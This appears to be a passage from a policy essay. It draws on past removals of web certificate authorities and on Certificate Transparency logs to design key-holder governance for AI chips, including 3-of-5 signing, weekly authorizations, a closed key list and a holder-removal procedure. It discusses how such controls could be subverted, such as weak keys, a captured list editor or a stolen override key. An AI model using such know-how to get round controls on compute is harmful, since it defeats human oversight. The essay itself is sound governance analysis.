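Most removals are routine retirements, not punishments. Mozilla stops trusting a root for websites once its key is more than 15 years old, according to Mozilla's *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*. Mozilla (2026) listed 13 root removals and 11 withdrawals of website trust in a single round of changes that spring. These retirements also give Mozilla regular practice in removing roots.

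### Fast for some, slow for others

| Authority | Main fault | Notice before the first browser makers rejected new certificates | Existing certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Hid a break-in that produced false certificates | None | Rejected within days |
| CNNIC, 2015 | Gave signing power to a firm that intercepted traffic | None | Worked for a limited time |
| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | Backdated certificates and a concealed takeover | None | Chrome rejected the last in September 2017 |
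| Symantec, 2017–18 | Poor supervision of partners | About four months | Chrome rejected the last in October 2018 |
| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated rule-breaking | 137 days | Worked until they expired |
| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock, 2025 | Repeated failures and unkept promises | 62 days | Worked until they expired |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Eight private keys that anyone could guess | None | The eight had no customers, but about 30,800 certificates under the same root needed replacing |

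In the summer of 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch certificate authority, and created at least 531 false certificates. Somebody used one of them to intercept Google traffic, mostly in Iran. DigiNotar had noticed the break-in in July but told neither the public nor the browser makers. After an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning in Chrome at the end of August, the browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates within days, and the company was bankrupt by 20 September. Mozilla initially exempted certificates used by Dutch government services, relying on the government's own assessment, but blocked them a few days later.

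Five months earlier, attackers had obtained nine false certificates through a partner of Comodo, a much larger authority. Google added the nine to Chrome's blocklist, but Comodo stayed in business as a trusted authority. Its size probably helped, though Comodo had also reported the attack promptly.

The closest precedent for removing a holder backed by a major power is the case of CNNIC, the Chinese body that runs the .cn domain. CNNIC had given an Egyptian company an intermediate certificate, which the company used in a device that impersonated Google's websites. Google found out on 20 March 2015 and announced on 1 April that Chrome would stop recognizing CNNIC's root certificates. Mozilla followed a day later. CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible", but it had no court or council to appeal to.

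Symantec was much harder to remove because it was one of the world's largest certificate authorities. In March 2017, Google engineers said that Symantec's partners had wrongly issued at least 30,000 certificates over several years, while Symantec admitted to 127. Chrome did not reject the last of the old certificates until October 2018. Mozilla delayed its own final step by about two months because more than 1% of the top million websites still depended on them. DigiCert, another authority, had bought Symantec's certificate business and issued replacements, so customers could switch before the deadline.

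The 2025 removals show the same caution. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gave Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock about two months' notice. Mozilla considered delaying the scheduled retirement of one of Chunghwa's ageing roots because about 12,000 certificates for Taiwanese government websites needed replacing, according to its *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA*.

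Dependence on some certificate authorities clearly delayed their removal, but the type of failure also mattered. DigiNotar and eMudhra created an immediate danger, whereas Symantec and Entrust were removed mainly for years of poor practice, so waiting a few months was much safer in their cases. Every locked chip would depend on the key holders, so a holder needed for every signature would be harder to remove than Symantec was, while one that the scheme could do without for a few months would be much easier to remove.

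### Eight keys smaller than 256

The Indian certificate authority eMudhra created the eight bad keys in a formal key ceremony on 30 April 2025. A private key of that type should be a random number more than 100 digits long. Each of these keys was a number below 256, and one was 4, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026). The company blamed a faulty script that had made a second, weaker set of keys with labels similar to those of the good ones.

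Nobody reported the problem for almost 18 months. On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne proved it by signing the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" with all eight keys. Mozilla received his report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. By 25 October eMudhra had said it would leave the business.

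Other software took longer to reject the bad certificates. *Aftermath of the eMudhra weak private keys, and macOS command-line tools* (2026) found that several tools supplied with Macs could still accept them on 2 November. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda warned that outdated and embedded devices might continue to trust them, according to Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026).

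An AI chip with public keys fixed in its circuitry would be in the same position as those devices. If one holder's private key were 4, anyone could supply that holder's signature, even if the holder refused to sign, so a 3-of-5 rule would effectively become a 2-of-4 rule for as long as the chips were in use. Before a factory makes the first chip, several independent teams should test every public key for known weaknesses. Having witnesses at a ceremony isn't enough, and the usual tools didn't check for private keys of this type that were too small. Within an hour of the report, Google ran a more thorough tool over every authority certificate that Chrome trusts and found no other weak keys.

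### Logs that anyone can read

After DigiNotar, Google engineers designed *Certificate Transparency*, a system of public logs that record website certificates. It works like this:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a version of it to one or more logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, typically within a day.
3. The website presents the timestamps with its certificate, and a browser that enforces the system rejects certificates without them.
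4. Website owners and researchers search the logs for certificates that shouldn't exist.

A log's operator can't quietly delete an entry. The log combines cryptographic fingerprints of its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one fingerprint covers the whole log. Deleting or changing an entry would change that final fingerprint, which the operator signs and outsiders can save. In a log with a billion entries, proving that one is included takes about 30 fingerprints, because 2^30 is a little over a billion. An operator could still show different versions of the log to different people, so observers need to compare what they see.

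In September 2015, Google found in the logs that Symantec had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. The logs also help browsers enforce deadlines. WoSign had backdated certificates to get around a ban on an outdated signing method, so Chrome now uses the logs' timestamps, which an authority can't backdate by itself.

The logs contain no certificates made with eMudhra's weak keys, so nobody could have used the keys against browsers that require log entries. But *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) warns that many other programs don't require log entries. This is a strong reason to make Buterin's optional blockchain check compulsory, since a log protects only the machines that require it.

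A log is less useful when a key holder doesn't sign, because a missing signature could mean a justified pause, a power cut, a kidnapped director or sabotage. Each holder should therefore publish a signed message every week, either an authorization or a refusal with reasons. If neither appears, something has gone wrong. A signed refusal also proves that somebody can still use the key, though not that they were free to choose.

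### Governments against the browser makers

Four American organizations decide which certificate authorities most of the world's browsers accept, and no treaty gives them that power. Two of them, Google and Microsoft, have a conflict of interest because they also run certificate authorities. When Microsoft's authority missed a five-day limit for cancelling faulty certificates, a commenter asked how it could hope to stay trusted after what had happened to Entrust, according to Mozilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*.

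The European Union challenged this power in 2021, when the Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognize certain website certificates from authorities that a member state supervises and puts on an official list. Supporters wanted users to see which company was behind a website, and disliked letting a few foreign firms decide which European authorities could do business.

Hundreds of security researchers objected in an open letter in 2023. They feared that any member state could approve an authority that helped it spy on web traffic across the EU, and that browser makers couldn't remove it without official permission. The fear had some basis, because in 2013 an authority under France's cybersecurity agency issued false certificates for Google's websites. The agency called it human error, and Google limited the agency's certificates to French domains.

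The final law, adopted in 2024, keeps browser makers' duty to recognize the approved certificates but leaves them free to secure web traffic as they think best. They can also take precautions against a particular certificate if they have substantiated security concerns. They must report this to the authorities, who investigate and can ask them to lift the precautions.

Chips could reasonably use the same division of work, with technical experts able to suspend a key at once and a body with more legitimacy deciding whether to remove it permanently. Governments fought for three years over which companies may vouch for websites. They would fight much harder over who can change the list of chip key holders, so the founding treaty has to settle that before anyone builds the chips.

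### The power to edit the list

Whoever can edit a chip's list of accepted keys has more power than any holder on it. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an editor who can add three keys of its own can authorize all the chips alone. A chipmaker's firmware key poses the same danger.

If nobody can edit the list, the chips will accept a stolen or badly made key for as long as they last. The best compromise is probably a closed list. The factory would build in the keys of five active holders and a few reserves, and later messages could only retire a key permanently or activate a reserve. This resembles what Aarne and Petrie call a ratchet, a rule that allows later changes in only one direction. They think technical limits on future rules are hard to write in general, but a limit on changes to a short list of keys should be much easier.

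The two reserves might run out. If each of the five seats had a 2% chance per year of needing a replacement, there would be about one removal on average over a chip's ten-year life, and about an 8% chance of a third removal, which the reserves couldn't cover. Adding a third reserve would reduce the risk of running out to about 2%.

Changes to the list could be sent with the weekly authorization. A device that isn't updated can keep trusting eMudhra's keys for years, but a chip that never received the new list would soon stop working. This also makes a faulty list dangerous, so engineers should test every change on real chips first.

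### A procedure for removing one of five holders

This procedure assumes a 3-of-5 rule, a closed list and the independent tribunal from the charter. The tribunal has a key that can approve changes to the list but can't authorize chips.

1. **Grounds.** A holder can lose its place if someone else may be able to use its key, if it signs in secret, if it refuses inspection, if a government takes control of its staff or sites, or if it misses three weeks in a year without a signed refusal. Refusing to authorize the chips and publishing the reasons is never a ground.
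2. **Evidence.** Anyone may submit evidence, and the holder's answer is public unless it would help an attacker.
3. **Suspension.** Three of the other four holders can suspend the key for up to 60 days. They can suspend only one holder at a time.
4. **Decision.** The tribunal hears the holder and rules before the suspension ends. Permanent removal needs the tribunal's signature and those of three of the other four holders.
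5. **Replacement.** The same signatures activate a reserve, which has already signed practice messages every week for at least a year. No reserve can become active during a pause.
6. **Continuity.** The other four holders keep signing throughout, and the chips still need three signatures.
7. **Retirement.** The chips permanently retire the old key, and witnesses watch the former holder destroy its copies.

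A reliable holder should rarely reach the limit of three missed weeks. If misses are independent, a holder that misses one deadline in 1,000 would reach the limit in about one year in 45,000. A holder that misses one in 20 would reach it in almost half of all years.

Removing holders who refuse to sign would be an obvious way to end a pause, so the procedure treats suspension and replacement differently. If three holders are refusing and two are signing, suspending one of the three still leaves only two signatures, and the chips stay off. Replacing that holder with a reserve willing to sign would add the third signature and restart them. Suspension can therefore be fast, but replacement has to wait until the pause is over.

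While a seat is empty, two refusals can stop the chips instead of three. On the earlier assumption of one miss in a thousand, the chance of an accidental halt would rise from 0.00005% a year to about 0.03%, which is tolerable for a couple of months. The political risk is more serious. A government that controlled two holders might invent a complaint against a third so that its two refusals would be enough, though it would still need one more holder's vote to suspend the third.

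Three bad holders could block each other's removal and stop the chips indefinitely, even if the member states had voted under the charter to end the pause. The founders could give the member states a key that overrides the holders. But anyone who stole that key, or controlled enough of the member states, could run the world's AI chips without the holders' agreement.
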